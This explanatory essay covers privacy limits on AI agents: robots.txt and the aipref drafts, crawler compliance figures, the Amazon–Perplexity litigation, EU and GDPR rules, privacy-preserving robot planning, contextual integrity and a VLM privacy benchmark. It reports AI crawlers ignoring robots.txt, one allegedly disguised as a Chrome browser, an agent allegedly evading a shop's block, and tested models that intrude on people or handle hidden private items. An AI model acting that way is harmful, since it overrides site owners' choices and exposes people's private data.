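The first line starts a group of rules for every visitor that has no group of its own. The second is a request that those visitors not fetch any page whose path, the part of the address after the site's name, begins with /customers/. The third makes an exception for reviews. Both rules match the path /customers/reviews/may, but the exception applies because its match is longer, at 19 characters rather than 11. If two rules of equal length conflict, the more permissive one applies, as Illyes and Thomson (2026) explain in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with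 Content in HTTP*. No rule matches /prices, so any visitor in this group may read the price list.

The last two lines exclude a visitor called ExampleBot from the whole site. ExampleBot follows only its own group, so it may not read the reviews either. An agent with a name the file doesn't list falls under the first group. According to *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), a survey of 7,593 websites by Sun, Zhuang and Giles found a group like this in most of the files that contained any rules.

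A robots.txt file lets a site owner set rules by visitor and path, but not by purpose. A roofer, for example, can't use it to admit an agent that is comparing prices and exclude one that is compiling a list of his customers. Visitors also supply their own names, and can lie. Compliance is voluntary, because the server will still deliver a forbidden page unless the owner has blocked it by other means. The file is also public, so a dishonest visitor can use it to find the pages the owner has put off limits.

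### Stating permitted uses

Some companies give their crawlers different names for different purposes. OpenAI uses GPTBot for training and OAI-SearchBot for search, so a site can refuse one and admit the other, as AI観測ラボ's *検索には載せたい。でもAI学習には使わないで。IETFの「aipref」とは？* (2026) describes. This works only if the site's owner knows each company's crawler names and the company keeps its training and search crawlers separate.

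The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, is working on a common vocabulary instead. Under Illyes and Thomson's draft, an owner could add this line to a group in robots.txt:

```
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
```

The Allow and Disallow rules would still govern whether a crawler may fetch a page. The owner would use the new line to state preferences for how the crawler uses the page afterwards. A crawler would apply the preferences in force when it fetched the page, so a later change wouldn't affect copies it already held.

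The August draft of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defined two uses, training and search. Training means changing the learned parameters of a model that generates content. Search means directing people to the original page with a link and perhaps an excerpt, but no generated summary. In September, *「検索はOK、学習はNG」をrobots.txtに書く草案* (日高, 2026) described version 08. That version has three categories, which AI観測ラボ lists as training, AI answers and search.

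The category for AI answers is the closest to what the insurer's agent does, and it is contentious. According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-aipref-01* (2026), some participants at an April meeting argued that AI systems' retrieval of pages was replacing search traffic and hurting small publishers. Another objected that controlling how people use published information conflicts with the basic bargain of the open web. The group also discussed users who get around a site's crawler rules by pasting an address into a chatbot.

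The IETF aimed to submit both documents for publication in August 2026, but they were still drafts at the end of October. The group's charter, *AI Preferences (aipref)*, excludes work on technical enforcement and on authenticating crawlers. Keller and Thomson let recipients decide whether to follow a preference.

In late October, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced plans to support a narrower proposal by Anthropic's Kevin Kelley (Cooper, 2026, *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*). Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* names a purpose in the User-agent line, where robots.txt normally names a crawler. This opt-out is also voluntary, and the companies have different timetables for supporting it (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*). Its meaning may also vary between companies. Google will apply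 it to grounding as well as training; in grounding, its Gemini model uses other sources to support an answer (Rijo, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*).

A training opt-out wouldn't stop the insurer's agent from reading a claimant's holiday post, because the agent isn't training a model. A preference about AI answers might cover the agent, but it would apply equally to an insurer and a travel agency. The claimant may have no say in either, since the social network controls its own robots.txt file and can permit uses of her posts that she would refuse.

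### How far AI crawlers obey

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) measured how well 130 self-declared bots complied with different versions of the robots.txt file on one institution's websites over 40 days. One version called for a 30-second wait between pages, another allowed access only to certain pages, and the strictest disallowed everything except robots.txt itself for most bots. In the study's scoring, 1 means full compliance.

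| Type of bot | 30-second wait | Certain pages only | No pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | 0.91 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| AI data scrapers | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| AI search crawlers | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

No type of bot obeyed all three versions of the file well. AI assistants complied fully when the file excluded them from the whole site, but poorly when it excluded them from only part of it, as the roofer's file does. A bot that visits once an hour can score well for waiting without reading the file, so the researchers compared the bots' behaviour with what they did under the ordinary file. The figures come from one institution's sites, and companies may have changed their bots since. Bots that disguise themselves may behave worse than those that give their names.

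In August 2025 Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, published a test for disguised bots. It created new sites that no search engine had indexed, excluded all bots from them and asked the AI search company Perplexity about the sites. Perplexity's service returned details of their contents, and Cloudflare traced this to a crawler posing as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity disputed that the traffic was its own and argued that fetching a page because a user has asked about it isn't crawling.

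### A crawler or the user's browser

If Perplexity is right about that, much of what looks like a violation of robots.txt isn't one, because the file is meant for automatic crawlers and not for people's browsers. Google and Perplexity both say in their documentation that fetches made at a user's request generally ignore the file.

A lawsuit between Amazon and Perplexity raises the same dispute under US hacking law. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an Assistant that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. According to PPC Land, Amazon alleged that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version to evade it. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to stop, finding strong evidence that the Assistant entered accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's.

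Amazon argues that the Assistant does much more than display pages, and that Perplexity itself has compared it to an efficient human shopper. In September, Amazon's spokesperson said that apps that buy things for customers should "operate openly" and respect a shop's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Openness matters because a shop has to recognise an agent before it can decide how to treat it.

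Perplexity replies that only its users access Amazon's servers. It compares the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. On this view, customers who may visit a shop themselves may also use software to help them.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the order on 4 August 2026. Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026) sets out the technical facts the court relied on. Comet runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser. The Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to click but never contact Amazon directly. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act penalises intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. The judges held that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the user was accessing Amazon.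 McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) reports that they also worried that Amazon's reading of the Act could turn ordinary people who use agents into criminals.

The court limited its ruling to the word "access" and the facts before it, without deciding whether an agent is a browser in general. It left Amazon free to regulate its users through its terms of service. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the court rejected Amazon's bid to overturn the decision. Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that was contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers. The accusation could matter a great deal if the disputed statement concerned how the Assistant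 works.

The browser comparison is strongest when someone asks an agent to open one page that they would otherwise have opened themselves. It is weaker for the insurer, whose agent would read 1,000 pages if it read 25 for each of 40 addresses. An employee who spent two minutes on each would need about 33 hours, and would probably skip most of the pages. The insurer's scraper may also run on a server that contacts websites directly, unlike Perplexity's.

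Under the court's reasoning, the insurer, as the agent's user, would be responsible for the access. But the dispute concerns only permission from the user and the website. Amazon's customers let the Assistant into their own accounts, while the claimant hasn't given the insurer permission to study her holidays.

### The ban on untargeted face scraping

The EU's AI Act restricts scraping according to both its purpose and its target. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(e) has prohibited AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through "untargeted scraping of facial images" from the internet or security camera footage. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban is aimed at databases like that of Clearview AI, an American company that collected billions of facial images from the web so that police could search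 them for a match.

The EU's AI Act doesn't define "untargeted" scraping. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 compare it to a vacuum cleaner that takes in as much as possible without focusing on particular people. Scraping is targeted if the operator instructs the tool to collect the faces of specific individuals or a predefined group. An agent would break the rule by copying every face from a town's social media into a recognition database, but not by looking only for pictures of one person, even though it would be observing that person more closely than anyone in the town-wide search.

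The guidelines set no maximum size for a group, so "the residents of these 40 addresses" and "everyone who lives in Lyon" both count as predefined groups. An agent could also build the same database by running a separate search for each resident. Regulators therefore have good reason to look at the whole collection rather than at each search.

As worded, the ban also doesn't cover scraping names, number plates or descriptions of people's habits. Nor does it cover collecting faces to train a program that generates pictures of imaginary people, since this creates no recognition database. It probably doesn't cover an agent that compares two holiday photographs and stores neither face. Other laws, especially the GDPR, may still apply in all these cases.

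### Personal data on public pages

In August 2023, twelve data-protection authorities, including those of the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, stated jointly that personal information on public pages is still subject to privacy law in most countries. Under the GDPR, the insurer needs a legal basis for collecting this information. The most likely basis is legitimate interest, which requires that the interest is lawful, that the data are necessary to pursue it, and that the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. The duties fall on whoever decides why and how to process the data, whether the agent counts as a crawler or a browser.

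The Dutch authority took one of the strictest positions. In May 2024 it said that scraping by private organisations and individuals is almost always illegal, apart from narrow cases such as a company looking for news about itself. In an example very close to the storm assessment, it said an insurer may not scrape public social media profiles to decide whether to accept an applicant. Part of its reasoning was weakened in October 2024, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a purely commercial interest can be legitimate, which the authority had long denied. The insurer would still have to show that the scraping was necessary and that its interest was fairly balanced against the applicant's interests.

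France's CNIL is more permissive. In its June 2025 guidance on developing AI systems, it accepted that legitimate interest can justify scraping if the developer sets precise criteria in advance, deletes irrelevant data and avoids sites that clearly object through robots.txt or similar means. A regulator that follows this approach could count ignoring robots.txt against an organisation, even though the file itself is not legally binding.

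The GDPR also requires an organisation that gets someone's data from another source to tell that person, usually within a month. Large scrapers can argue that contacting millions of strangers would take disproportionate effort. The insurer would struggle to make this argument about 40 policyholders whose addresses it already has.

### The price list and the holiday posts

The roofer's price list is the easy case because the agent needs local prices to estimate repairs, the file permits the visit, and the page need not contain any personal data beyond the roofer's business details. The agent learns nothing about the claimant from it. If the same site had a gallery of customers' homes, the agent could read the prices and skip the gallery.

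The holiday posts are harder to judge because they may be relevant. A photograph taken before the claimant left might show the roof intact. The dates might also show how long the house was empty, and many home insurance policies reduce cover after 30 or 60 days. Even a strict auditor might therefore accept the agent's reason for reading the posts.

Suppose one claim in 200 involves a house that was empty for too long, and detecting it saves the insurer $10,000. If the posts always revealed this, reading them would be worth $50 per claimant on average, and an agent with free access would read all 40 claimants' posts. But it would have to read about 200 people's posts to find one such case, learning about their holidays and whatever else the posts revealed about their health, religion and children.

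A less intrusive method is for the insurer to ask every claimant when the house was last occupied. Some will lie, and the insurer won't catch all of them. If a neighbour's statement or a meter reading contradicted one claimant's answer, the insurer would have a much better case for reading her public posts, but only those from the dates in question. Reading every claimant's posts to find a reason for suspicion would be hard to justify as necessary or proportionate.

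The insurer could enforce part of this in software by letting the agent open roofers' sites, weather records and property listings, and blocking social networks unless an employee approved a search about a named claimant. This resembles a geofence, with web addresses in place of coordinates, and it has similar problems. Some roofers publish their prices only on a social network, where the agent couldn't see them. A blocked post may also be copied on another site, or a search engine may show part of it, such as "back from ten weeks in Crete", in its results, so the agent could read the information without opening the blocked page.

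## Limits on what the agent can learn

An agent that reads "back from ten weeks in Crete" in a search result has learned what the blocked post contained. Its tool calls followed the rules, so the limit on observation did not protect the claimant. A limit on knowledge would instead restrict what the agent can conclude, whichever sources it uses. Let K be the set of situations still possible given everything the agent has seen. Each informative observation shrinks K. To keep the claimant's absence private, K must always contain at least one situation in which she was away and one in which she was at home.

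Limiting what the agent can learn is closer to what the claimant wants, since she probably cares more about what the insurer finds out than about which page it opened. It is harder to enforce, because software can read the target from a tool call but has to infer what the agent could conclude from the result.

### Privacy by design

The simplest way to keep an agent from learning something is to give it tools that never supply it. This is a form of privacy by design, the practice of building privacy limits into a system's hardware, defaults and data flows instead of relying on later restraint. Ann Cavoukian, Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner from 1997 to 2014, developed the term in the 1990s. In *Privacy by Design*, she recounts her office's work on Highway 407, a new electronic toll road whose cameras and sensors recorded passing cars for billing. That work led to a system of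 anonymous accounts. She also praises software that hides people's identities in security footage as the camera records it, until the police need the footage as evidence.

In 1999 her office and the Dutch data-protection authority published *Intelligent Software Agents* (Borking, van Eck and Siepel), a report on how to protect consumers who use these agents. The insurer's neighbour is in a weaker position than those consumers because the agent isn't hers.

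Cavoukian's office set out seven principles of privacy by design in 2009, and the world's privacy commissioners adopted them in Jerusalem the following year, according to Irish Tech News' *Collected by Design*. Article 25 of the EU's GDPR (2016) then made a version of the idea compulsory. It requires organisations to build data-protection measures into their systems, both when they choose how to process data and while they process it, though they may take cost, risk and the state of technology into account. By default, they may process only the personal data "necessary for each specific purpose". This covers how much they collect, what they do with it, how long they keep it and who can see it.

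The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national regulators. Its *Data protection by design & by default* (2026) explains that the amount of data includes its level of detail, and advises organisations to check whether aggregated or less detailed data would be enough. For a camera, this could mean recording at a lower resolution, or blacking out everything except the insured roof before the picture leaves the device. The device could also delete each picture within hours. Under the most restrictive option, a program on the drone examines the roof and sends only an answer, such as "damaged", instead of an image.

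*Privacy-Sensitive Monitoring With a Mix of IR Sensors and Cameras* (Rajgarhia, Stann and Heidemann, 2004) describes a system that combines cameras with infrared sensors to balance security against privacy. A simple infrared sensor can detect that someone is in a room without showing who it is.

Bygrave argued in *Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2017) that Article 25 gave too little incentive to build privacy into systems and would probably have limited influence on their design. The article's duties fall on the organisation that decides how to use the data, so they affect a drone manufacturer mainly through its customers. The EDPB tells those customers to demand guarantees from their suppliers, which a large insurer can do more easily than a small one.

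Cavoukian also argues that privacy need not come at the expense of other aims. This is true of some systems, but a problem from robotics shows exactly when privacy does require a trade-off.

### The panda tracker

In 2008 the roboticist Jason O'Kane imagined a robot that follows a giant panda through a nature reserve and reports roughly where it is, so that staff can look after it. Poachers may intercept the robot's messages or break into the robot. In the worst case they obtain everything it has recorded, though they can't steer it. The robot must therefore avoid collecting the panda's exact position. Zhang and Shell (2018) point out in *Complete characterization of a class of privacy-preserving tracking problems* that blurring or deleting the data afterwards can't protect the panda, because the poachers may have altered the software that does this to keep a copy.

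Here K is the region where the panda could be, and O'Kane set two bounds on it. K must fit inside a large disk, or the reports will be too vague to help the staff. It must also contain a smaller disk, or the poachers will know where to look. The robot has to satisfy both bounds after every reading, indefinitely.

The region where the panda could be grows whenever the panda moves, because it could have gone in any direction, and can shrink when the robot takes a reading. O'Kane's sensor supplies only two bits of information, enough to identify which of the four quadrants around the robot contains the panda. The robot controls how much it learns by choosing where to stand. From the middle of the region, a reading rules out roughly three-quarters of it. If the robot stands far enough to one side that the whole region lies in one quadrant, the reading rules out none of it. A sensor with eight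 sectors would make it harder for the robot to avoid learning too much, because each sector is narrower.

Zhang and Shell analysed a simpler version in which the panda moves along a line, so that K is an interval. It has four quantities:

- rₚ, the shortest interval that keeps the panda safe from poachers;
- rₜ, the longest interval that is still useful to the staff;
- δ, the length that the panda's movement adds to the interval between readings, since it can move up to δ/2 either way;
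- c, the number of points at which the sensor can cut the line, after which it reports which of the c + 1 parts contains the panda.

If the interval has length L and the robot cuts it into i equal parts after the panda moves, the new length is

L′ = (L + δ) / i.

Zhang and Shell prove that the robot only needs to consider equal parts. Unequal cuts produce one part longer than average and another shorter, and the panda could be in either.

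Suppose poachers can find the panda if they can narrow its position to an interval shorter than 100 metres, and staff need an interval no longer than 200 metres. The panda can move 75 metres either way between readings, so the interval grows by δ = 150 metres. The sensor then cuts the interval in half and reports whether the panda is in the "left" or "right" half. An interval that starts at 120 metres grows to 270 and is cut to 135, then grows to 285 and is cut to 142.5. The length after each reading approaches 150 metres, which is between the two limits. Any starting length L from 100 to 200 metres works, because the length after the next reading, (L + 150)/2, is always between 125 and 175 metres.

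More generally, the robot succeeds from any permitted starting length if there is a whole number a, no larger than c, for which

a × rₚ ≤ δ ≤ a × rₜ.

It does so by cutting the interval into a + 1 equal parts each time. In the example, a is 1, and 150 is halfway between 100 and 200.

### When no strategy satisfies both bounds

If the staff need to know the panda's position to within 120 metres and nothing else changes, the robot must break one of the bounds at the first reading, whatever its sensor. The interval starts between 100 and 120 metres long and grows to between 250 and 270. Cutting it into two parts leaves at least one that is 125 metres or longer, which is too vague, while cutting it into three or more leaves at least one that is 90 metres or shorter, which is too precise. With this panda and these poachers, the tightest tracking bound that any robot can guarantee is 150 metres.

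A better sensor does help when the panda is faster. If the panda can move 125 metres either way, δ is 250. With the original bounds of 100 and 200 metres, a robot with one cut eventually loses track, because repeated halving brings the interval towards 250 metres. A robot with two cuts can divide the interval into thirds, which brings it towards 125 metres. In general, tracking fails if δ is greater than c × rₜ.

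In some cases the outcome depends on what the robot knows at the start. Zhang and Shell give an example with bounds of 76 and 101.3, a δ of 227 and up to four cuts. If the interval starts at 90, the robot can continue forever by choosing correctly between three and four parts. If the interval starts at 96, it runs out of safe choices at the third reading. The robot could avoid this by discarding some of its initial knowledge, provided the poachers hadn't already obtained it.

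Extra cuts matter only when rₜ is smaller than δ. Zhang and Shell calculated what share of the combinations of bounds in this range might be achievable as the number of cuts increases without limit, and their result implies a ceiling of about 77 per cent. They also proved that some cases remain impossible in two or more dimensions. On a plane, for example, a robot with O'Kane's two-bit sensor can't be guaranteed to track a panda that can move farther between readings than the width of the tracking disk.

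These are worst-case results, in which the panda moves as inconveniently as possible and the poachers use all the data perfectly. A robot that could accept a small chance of failure might do better. But the results show that good design cannot always satisfy both privacy and usefulness. If the insurer needs more detail than its customers can safely reveal, somebody has to relax one requirement.

Privacy is also harder to maintain for the roofs than for the panda, because a swimming pool doesn't move. Old readings of the panda become less informative as it moves, but when δ is zero, the interval never grows back. Once the interval is shorter than 2 × rₚ, any cut that divides it could leave less than rₚ, so the robot has to stop taking informative readings. An agent that observes fixed property therefore needs a limit on everything it learns over time, as well as on what it learns from each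 picture.

### Plans that give too much away

The panda's robot protects its secret by never learning it. *Finding plans subject to stipulations on what information they divulge* (Zhang, Shell and O'Kane, 2018) describes a task where the robot has to learn the secret. A robot inspects a nuclear facility and must report whether radioactivity is high or low. The facility has one of two types of reactor, and the owner wants to keep the type secret. But the robot has to take its measurement in a different place for each type, so it must first look for a blue light that reveals the type.

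The researchers therefore limit what an onlooker could infer. They describe the facility as a network of states, linked by the robot's actions and observations. A disclosure policy specifies what the onlooker perceives, and can make two different actions look the same. For every sequence the onlooker might perceive, the program calculates the set of states that could have produced it. It then checks this set against a stipulation, a logical formula about what the onlooker may and may not know. Here the formula would require the set to include both reactor types if it includes either, but only one level of radioactivity. The program accepts a plan only if it always completes the task and never violates the formula. If the onlooker can see where the robot goes, the program rejects a plan that sends the robot straight to the measuring point for one type of reactor.

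This can produce plans that look wasteful. In another example, the robot is on a five-sided loop and could turn off to a charging station at its next step, but it first travels all the way around so that the onlooker can't tell which of two stations it has reached. The purpose audit described earlier would probably flag the extra circuit as redundant, because it doesn't help charge the robot, unless the auditor included confidentiality in the model of the task.

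An onlooker can also learn from knowing the plan in advance. *What does my knowing your plans tell me?* (Zhang, Shell and O'Kane, 2018) gives the example of a robotic wheelchair that avoids occupied bedrooms. A therapist receives a record of its movements to check that the user gets outside every day, but the user doesn't want the record to reveal where a guest is sleeping. If the therapist knows that the wheelchair always checks the main bedroom first, the rest of the record can show whether the guest is there. In the paper's test, disclosing the exact plan violated the privacy requirement, but disclosing only the layout of the house did not.

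The insurer's agent could leak information in the same way. If the insurer's staff know that the agent sends the drone only when a satellite picture suggests serious damage, they can work out from the flight log which roofs looked bad. Auditors need to know such rules to check the agent's decisions, so the insurer might have to show the rules to them but not to everyone who can see the log.

### Finding every sensor that would do

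An engineer can start with the task and ask which sensors would be enough, rather than choosing a sensor and then looking for a plan. *Abstractions for computing all robotic sensors* (Zhang and Shell, 2020) presents a program that finds every sensor that is enough for a given task. In its opening example, a robot must reach a charging station without falling down the stairs, but isn't sure where it is starting from. A camera, a distance sensor or a laser scanner would be enough on its own, though each requires a different plan. With the distance sensor, the robot reaches the charger without ever finding out which of two places it started from.

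The program represents a sensor by the groups of observations that the sensor can't tell apart. In a version of the charging problem with 11 possible observations, there are 2¹¹ − 1 = 2,047 groups, and a sensor is any collection of groups that together include all 11 observations. The program lists everything the robot could believe at each stage, then works backward from the goal and keeps the sensors for which some plan always succeeds. It found a working sensor with 767 groups, and any selection of these groups that still includes every observation also works. To add a privacy limit, the program would remove every belief that violates it before searching, so the remaining sensors would reveal enough for the task without revealing anything forbidden.

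Zhang and Shell (2021) argue in *Lattices of sensors reconsidered when less information is preferred* that a more informative sensor isn't necessarily better in such a search. Suppose one sensor always reports "1 or 2", and another sometimes reports "1" instead. The second gives no better guarantee that the robot will reach its goal, because the robot may still get the vaguer reading, but it may reveal something the robot should not know. By the same reasoning, a program that normally returns a damage grade but occasionally attaches a photograph could break a privacy limit without making the assessment more dependable in the worst case.

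The cost of these searches grows very quickly. The nuclear example used a grid of 12 squares and 96 states, and the program needed 11 seconds to find a plan when the researchers supplied the disclosure policy. When it had to find the plan and the policy together for the same building, it produced nothing in a reasonable time. The worst-case cost of that joint search grows in proportion to

2^(d × |U| × |V|),

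where d is the number of steps searched, |U| the number of actions and |V| the number of states. With only five steps, four actions and ten states, this is 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. The number of possible sensors grows quickly too. For a robot on a circular track with six segments, Zhang and Shell found 2,183 suitable sensors when they assumed a noiseless timer and 235,807 when they allowed for noise. An insurer could use these methods on a simplified model of one roof, but not on a whole neighbourhood.

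### What models infer from permitted observations

The calculations also require a complete account of what an observer could conclude. Geometry provides this for the panda, but a language model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge that nobody has listed. Since 2025, models that can crop and enlarge pictures have often been able to use the plants, road markings and buildings in an ordinary photograph to estimate where it was taken, even when the file contains no location. In 2026, researchers showed that agents could match some pseudonymous accounts to named people by comparing details in the accounts' posts with public profiles. The models still make mistakes, and a wrong identification can also do harm.

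Blurring a face or removing a name therefore leaves many useful clues. The same filter can also become less protective over time, because newer models may infer more from the same pixels. The insurer could tell its agent not to infer private facts, but that works only if the agent recognises what is private, and anyone else who obtained the data could still infer them.

An agent can infer some withheld information with simple arithmetic. Suppose a provider grades roof damage from 0 to 3, and the insurer covers nine of the ten houses in a street. To protect the tenth household, the provider gives the agent individual grades for the nine insured roofs and only an average for all ten. If the nine grades add up to 10 and the average is 1.3, the total for all ten roofs is 13, so the tenth roof has a grade of 3. Each answer seems harmless on its own, and a geofence would not help because the agent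 never requested the tenth roof.

### A damage score for each roof

The insurer could apply these ideas by giving its agent a damage score for each of the 40 roofs instead of pictures. The image provider would run a scoring program on its own computers and return a score from 0 to 3. In the simplest model, a house has four possible states, depending on whether the roof is damaged and whether there is a pool. The agent could identify the state from a full picture, but with a score that depends only on the roof, it could tell whether the roof is damaged and not whether there is a pool.

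Grading a roof on a four-level scale takes two bits, the same as O'Kane's sensor, so the agent receives 80 bits for all 40 roofs. The smallest satellite order, 25 square kilometres, contains 100 million pixels at 50 centimetres, or about 2.4 billion bits in uncompressed colour. The agent might lose nothing when deciding whether to send a surveyor, because a grade with the same rates of missed damage and false alarms as the earlier imperfect picture would be worth the same $79 a roof.

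The provider would have to control the questions as well as the answers. An agent that could request a score for any polygon might ask about each one-metre square of the neighbour's garden. If the program gave water and grass different scores, the results would outline her pool. The provider should therefore accept only the 40 registered roofs, limit the number of scores for each and refuse averages that would reveal information about a house left out of them.

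Scores also make mistakes harder to detect. With a picture, the agent or an employee might notice that the program had mistaken a shadow for a hole. A policyholder who disputes a low score needs a way to have a person look at the evidence. The provider could keep a cropped picture of the roof under seal until the appeal period ended. This would protect the policyholder's right to a fair assessment, but the picture could be stolen while it was stored. Cavoukian's reversible masking of security footage has the same weakness.

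Privacy law can still cover an assessment expressed as a score, because a score attached to an address can be information about an identifiable person. The EU is revising the GDPR, but its member states agreed in October 2026 to argue for keeping the current definition of personal data, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

The scoring program could run on the drone and discard each frame after grading it. This would protect the neighbour's privacy better than sending the frames to the insurer first. But she could not tell from the ground whether the drone was discarding the frames or storing them. She would need an independent inspector to check, or a camera that was physically unable to record her garden in detail.

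### Whether a general-purpose tool can be blinded

The damage score works because someone knew in advance what the agent would need. But a satellite provider has many kinds of customer, and a detail irrelevant to one may be essential to another. The insurer doesn't need to see people in gardens, but a rescue team does, and the tax inspector needs to see the pools. If the provider removed every detail that at least one task doesn't need, it would have nothing left to sell. Even the insurer may need to see something unexpected, such as a cracked tree about to fall on a roof that currently scores 0.

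One reply is that the provider can set the filter for each task without changing the satellite. The same picture could pass through a damage scorer for the insurer and a program that finds people for the rescue team. This fits Article 25, which limits processing to what is necessary for each specific purpose. A computer could find suitable filters for a small problem with a search like Zhang and Shell's, but a person would have to choose them for larger ones. The filter could also return "unable to score" for an unusual roof, and an employee could then approve a picture showing only that roof.

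This is a good answer for routine work, where the insurer can specify a useful result before the agent starts, but it is much less convincing for open-ended investigations. An agent trying to find out why a street flooded may not know whether it needs to see drains, walls or parked cars until it has looked, and each request for a wider view would weaken the filter.

A filter for each task also leaves the unfiltered data with the provider. It restricts what the agent and the insurer see, but someone who breaks into the provider's computers gets everything. In the same way, the poachers could steal the panda's exact position if the robot recorded it and hid it only from the staff. Preventing this kind of theft requires a sensor that never captures the detail, but such a sensor can't serve the customers who need it.

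## Social norms as limits on observing

A detail that a filter should hide from one customer may be exactly what another customer ought to see. The theory of contextual integrity explains the difference. It holds that a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of the setting it comes from. The American scholar Helen Nissenbaum introduced the theory in 2004. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes each flow by five parameters:

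- the sender, who passes the information on;
- the recipient, who gets it;
- the subject, whom it is about;
- the type of information, such as a diagnosis or a salary;
- the condition of transmission, such as consent, confidentiality or a warrant.

Privacy in Context's *Interactive Glossary*, a guide to the theory, tells analysts to identify the setting before they describe the flow, because people's expectations depend on it. Healthcare, education and friendship are all settings, each with its own roles and aims. Analysts must then specify all five parameters. In surveys that Nissenbaum ran with Kirsten Martin, people interpreted a practice in different ways when its description left one out.

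The theory defines privacy as information going where it should, rather than as secrecy or collecting as little as possible. A patient who describes her symptoms to a doctor therefore gives up no privacy. The theory also explains why people object to cameras in public places, even though any passer-by could see them there. They can look back at a passer-by but can't see who is watching through a camera.

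### The nurse and the insurer

Suppose a woman is recovering at home from a hip operation. A home-care company has put a camera in her bedroom with her agreement, and one afternoon it shows her going to the window without her walking frame. An agent could send the footage to her nurse or to the insurer that pays her while she can't work.

| Parameter | Nurse | Insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Home-care company | Home-care company |
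| Recipient | The nurse who treats her | The insurer's claims department |
| Subject | The patient | The patient |
| Type of information | How well she walks | How well she walks |
| Condition | In confidence, for her care, with her consent | Without her knowledge, to reassess her payments |

The nurse should see the picture because the patient might fall, but the insurer should not, even though the picture is relevant to its decision and would probably pass a test of purpose. Nissenbaum argues that both the patient's interests and the aims of healthcare support this norm. Patients who fear that medical information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or avoid treatment, which endangers them and sometimes others. This patient might switch off the camera and then fall with nobody watching.

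Whether a flow is proper can depend on a single parameter. If the patient sends the insurer a recording herself, to prove that she can't climb stairs, the flow is proper. If the camera shows the patient's daughter crying about a divorce, the nurse shouldn't keep watching, even though the nurse is the right recipient for pictures of the patient.

The five parameters don't specify what the recipient may do with the information. If the insurer bought the home-care company, it could acquire the recordings without any transfer that the norms clearly forbid. Anupam Datta, who also worked on the planning account of purpose, has urged Nissenbaum to add a sixth parameter that covers use, and she is increasingly persuaded.

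### Why no list captures the setting

People set geofences, lists of blocked websites and image filters before the agent starts work, but they can't specify the social setting in advance because it can change while the camera stays in place. Nissenbaum warns against thinking of settings as places. A kitchen becomes a healthcare setting when a nurse changes a patient's dressing there, and stops being one when she leaves and the family sits down to eat.

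An operator could write down that the nurse may see the bedroom, but could not list every visit, phone call and quarrel that might make the view improper. Many of the norms are also unwritten. The agent therefore has to notice what is happening, recognise which norm applies and follow it.

### A test in simulated rooms

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are VLMs from Privacy Awareness in the Physical World?*, tested these abilities in vision-language models, which interpret pictures as well as text. Their benchmark, ImmersedPrivacy, uses a modified version of VirtualHome, a Unity-based simulator of household activities. It has more than 400 scenarios set in homes, offices, restaurants and public venues. They tested 12 models, some of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

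The first of three tiers tests whether a model can identify private objects. The simulator puts one private object, such as a medical record or a social security card, on a piece of furniture with up to 19 ordinary objects. The model receives pictures of the scene from several angles and lists everything it classifies as sensitive. All the competent models did worse as the clutter increased. Five graduate students who saw the same pictures found the private object almost every time, even among 20 objects.

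In the second tier, the social setting changes while the task stays the same. A robot told to clean an office might find a meeting, one person typing or an empty room. The model must work out the setting from pictures and background sound, then choose the most appropriate action from a list. Vacuuming suits an empty room but not a meeting. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it was the action that human raters had scored highest on average. The highest score was 65 per cent, by Qwen3.5. GPT-5.4 got 64 per cent and GPT-4o mini 39 per cent.

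Some models intruded and others held back too much. When the task was to deliver water, nine out of ten models chose to talk to the resident, even if the resident was on the phone. Several chose to knock at an empty office or put off cleaning it, and several only watched when a museum visitor crossed a barrier. The scores understate how well some models did, because the models whose ratings were closest to people's tended to choose another action that the raters also considered appropriate.

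The third tier tests whether a model remembers a private matter when someone gives it a conflicting order. The model watches a video of a person hiding an object and hears why it should stay private. In one example, the person doesn't want the children to see some pill bottles. Someone who doesn't know this then asks the robot to take everything on the desk to a public filing cabinet. The model is given three possible actions and must select only the two that don't involve handling the hidden object. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, did so in 51 per cent of cases, compared with 14 per cent for random guessing. Most models scored below 30 per cent.

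Gemini 3.1 Pro protected privacy better than this score suggests. Of the actions it selected, 93 per cent left the hidden object alone, so most of its failures must have come from omitting a harmless action. Gemini 3 Flash and Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite instead selected all three actions more than half the time. Step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 46 to 51 per cent but lowered Qwen3.5's from 30 to 18 per cent. Replacing the sound with text generally made little difference, so the models' failures in the second and third tiers were not mainly due to misrecognised sounds.

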